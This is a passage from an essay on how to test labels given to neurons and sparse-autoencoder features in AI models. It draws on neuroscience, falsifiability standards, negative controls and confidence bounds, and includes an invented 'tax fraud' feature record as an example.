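These advantages leave less excuse for an untested label. The discoverers of the Aniston neuron could show their patient only 87 pictures in that session, but someone who names a feature after its ten strongest examples could easily test thousands more. However, outsiders can't inspect the parameters of most leading commercial models. Early vision in InceptionV1 is also small enough for people to study every neuron, with only about 1,000 distinct ones according to the essay, compared with about 150 million in human V1. A large language model has too many neurons for that to be practical.

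Even an exact intervention can mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues replaced part of a model's activity along the direction of a known feature. The model's behavior changed as expected, but activating a direction at right angles to the feature had the same effect. Such a change can activate a route through the model that normally plays no part in the behavior.

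### Features depend on the method that finds them

Labels for a sparse autoencoder's features are in one respect harder to support than labels for brain cells, because the features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. A brain cell exists before anyone records it, even if spike sorting sometimes mixes it up with its neighbors. Neurons and attention heads are likewise part of a model's design.

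Lin and Liu describe how Patrick Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one, and many features could be split into simpler ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which individual features varied between separately trained autoencoders, although the features as a group covered much the same part of the model's activity.

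If strengthening a direction makes a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, that remains true however researchers found the direction. So Lin and Liu go too far when they conclude that researchers can't justifiably attribute behavior to individual features if no set of features is the right one. But researchers can't assume that the direction is one of the model's own basic units.

### Advice drawn from neuroscience

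Several groups have proposed standards, partly based on neuroscience, for interpreting AI models. They agree that a claim should make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to improve a vague claim in steps. The first version, that selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function, predicts nothing definite. The second, that a network should contain selective neurons if selectivity matters, can be tested, but finding such neurons proves little. A better version predicts that removing them will lower accuracy.

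Their strongest version also predicts which errors an intervention will cause. For example, removing neurons selective for curves should make the network worse at recognizing round objects, and removing more selective neurons should do more damage. If the network instead represents curves by a pattern across many neurons, removing that pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), more recent work based on interventions comes closer to this standard, but its hypotheses are still weakly to moderately falsifiable.

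Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, ask how likely a method would be to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. They also object that many researchers stop once they find a part that affects the behavior. For example, researchers located layers of a GPT model that carry factual information, but a later study found that locating a fact this way didn't reliably show where to edit it.

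Hu and colleagues organized lessons like these into five principles. They add that every conclusion depends on how researchers made the measurement.

| Principle | What it asks about a label |
|---|---|
| Treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis | Is a single neuron, head or feature the right thing to label, or does a group do the work? |
| Distinguish information that is present from information in use | Does the rest of the model use what the unit carries? |
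| Distinguish having an effect from having a particular role | What operation does the unit perform, and what would other operations predict? |
| Distinguish roles from organization | How do the labeled units depend on one another? |
| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | Does the label hold across tasks, training runs and models? |

Silencing a brain region can change a behavior without revealing the region's role in it. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that receive the region's output. The immediate effect can therefore exaggerate what the region itself contributes.

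An experiment on mice illustrates organization. A motor area in each half of the brain keeps a planned movement ready during a delay. When researchers briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. AI researchers could make a similar comparison by removing two attention heads with the same label, first separately and then together.

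### Where the proposals disagree

Leavitt and Morcos are the most skeptical about single neurons. In another study, they trained image networks while discouraging neurons from becoming selective for particular classes. These networks worked about as well as networks trained normally, and some worked better. A network can therefore do without selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Hu and colleagues prefer to judge individual units case by case, because changing some of them affects a network's behavior.

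Researchers also disagree about where to begin. Vilas and colleagues want to start by defining an ability precisely, then identify the steps that could produce it, the basic operations behind those steps and the parts of the model that carry them out. They think findings at each level should help correct the others. In a 2024 comparison of neuroscience and AI research, He and colleagues similarly recommend studying networks at several levels, with different tools for each. Hu and colleagues think such broad frameworks don't explain how to get from a particular result to a claim about a mechanism. The principles they propose have no fixed order.

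A more basic disagreement is over whether there is one correct explanation. Vilas and colleagues look for mechanisms that stay the same across conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the evidence often fits several incompatible explanations equally well, and that researchers should then report all of them. Exhaustive searches of small networks have found many such explanations for the same behavior. By that standard, a well-supported label would list the rival descriptions that the tests did not rule out.

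Lin and Liu put more emphasis on stating assumptions, for example that removing a unit does not activate another route. They want researchers who make causal claims to list these assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if it were false. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section on them. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the readers of those papers saw only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't tell whether the full papers had such a section.

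### A record for each label

This advice can be turned into a short record for a single label. The example below uses an imaginary feature labeled "tax fraud" and invented results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The feature is active when a text describes tax fraud, and the model uses it to recognize tax fraud |
| Origin | Model version, layer and autoencoder; a similar feature appeared in four of five retrained autoencoders |
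| Inputs tested | 300 descriptions of tax fraud and 3,000 ordinary news passages, none of them used to write the label |
| Inputs where it fails | Inactive for 21 descriptions, mostly about sales tax; active for six ordinary passages, all about legal tax avoidance |
| Share of activity explained | About 60% of the feature's total activity in news text comes from passages about tax fraud |
| Negative control | No feature from 20 copies of the model with random parameters does as well on the same passages |
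| Intervention | Weakening the feature makes the model miss 40% of the tax frauds it normally recognizes, but only 2% of thefts |

The record separates the response claim from the causal claim, so a failed intervention would cast doubt only on the causal claim. The failures are also useful because they suggest a better label or a more specific feature to look for.

The negative control guards against mistaking chance for a real response. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an example of this mistake. In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for chance. A search through features carries the same risk. If each of a million features were on or off at random with equal probability,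 about 1,000 would be on for all ten texts in any given list.

Testing the chosen feature on new texts solves that problem, but doing better than chance isn't enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also describes a version of BERT with random parameters. A classifier using that model's activity could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. So a label's test result should also be better than the result from a random model. Randomizing just one part of the model can show whether that part matters.

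### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a label is right for all n new inputs in a random sample. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p with 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.

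| Inputs tested without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million inputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A hundred trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7%.

Whether a 3% false-alarm rate is good enough depends on the use. Suppose a monitor flags a text whenever the tax-fraud feature is active, and one text in 1,000 describes tax fraud. Among 100,000 texts, the monitor could correctly flag all 100 cases of fraud, but it would also flag about 3,000 ordinary texts, so only about 3% of its warnings would be right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%, and showing that would take about 3,000 ordinary texts without a false alarm. Researchers need a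 separate sample of real fraud cases to estimate how many the monitor misses.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Wang and colleagues built their sentences about Mary, John and other people from 15 templates. If the template determines whether a label fits, a thousand such sentences amount to only 15 tests. Even if all 15 succeeded and the templates were a random sample, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 18%.

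The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample. Results from a thousand English news articles are little evidence of how well the label fits Swahili, computer code or texts written to evade a monitor. Researchers should therefore also test inputs chosen to break the label, such as texts about legal tax avoidance. Failures on these inputs show where the label goes wrong, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. If researchers revise the label after seeing the failures, they need a new sample to test it.

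### Whether the tests are worth the cost

A model can have millions of features, so compiling a full record for each would take a huge amount of work, and a rough name is often enough to help someone find a feature worth studying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its standards because that work is meant to generate hypotheses. Vilas and colleagues also value incomplete accounts of a mechanism as guides to further research. A label needs a record when someone relies on it, for example to explain a model's behavior or detect harmful text.

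Many of the tests also take little computation. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers don't have to retrain the model, and some controls take no more computation than running it once. Researchers also don't need many random versions. If the real result beats 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Finding good test inputs and judging whether the label applies to them may well take more effort than running the model.

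Software can do some of the checking. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to check whether a written explanation reports evidence such as interventions, negative controls and tests on new data. In its example, an explanation of how a model handles sentences like the one about Mary and John met most of the criteria but lacked tests with different random starting points. Such a check can find missing evidence but can't establish whether the reported experiments were sound.

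Researchers might also fill in such records mechanically, a risk Lin and Liu acknowledge for their own proposal. They want reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty statements. As another safeguard, someone other than the label's author could choose some of the test inputs and try to make the label fail. If the model and the autoencoder are public, another team can do this without the original researchers' help.
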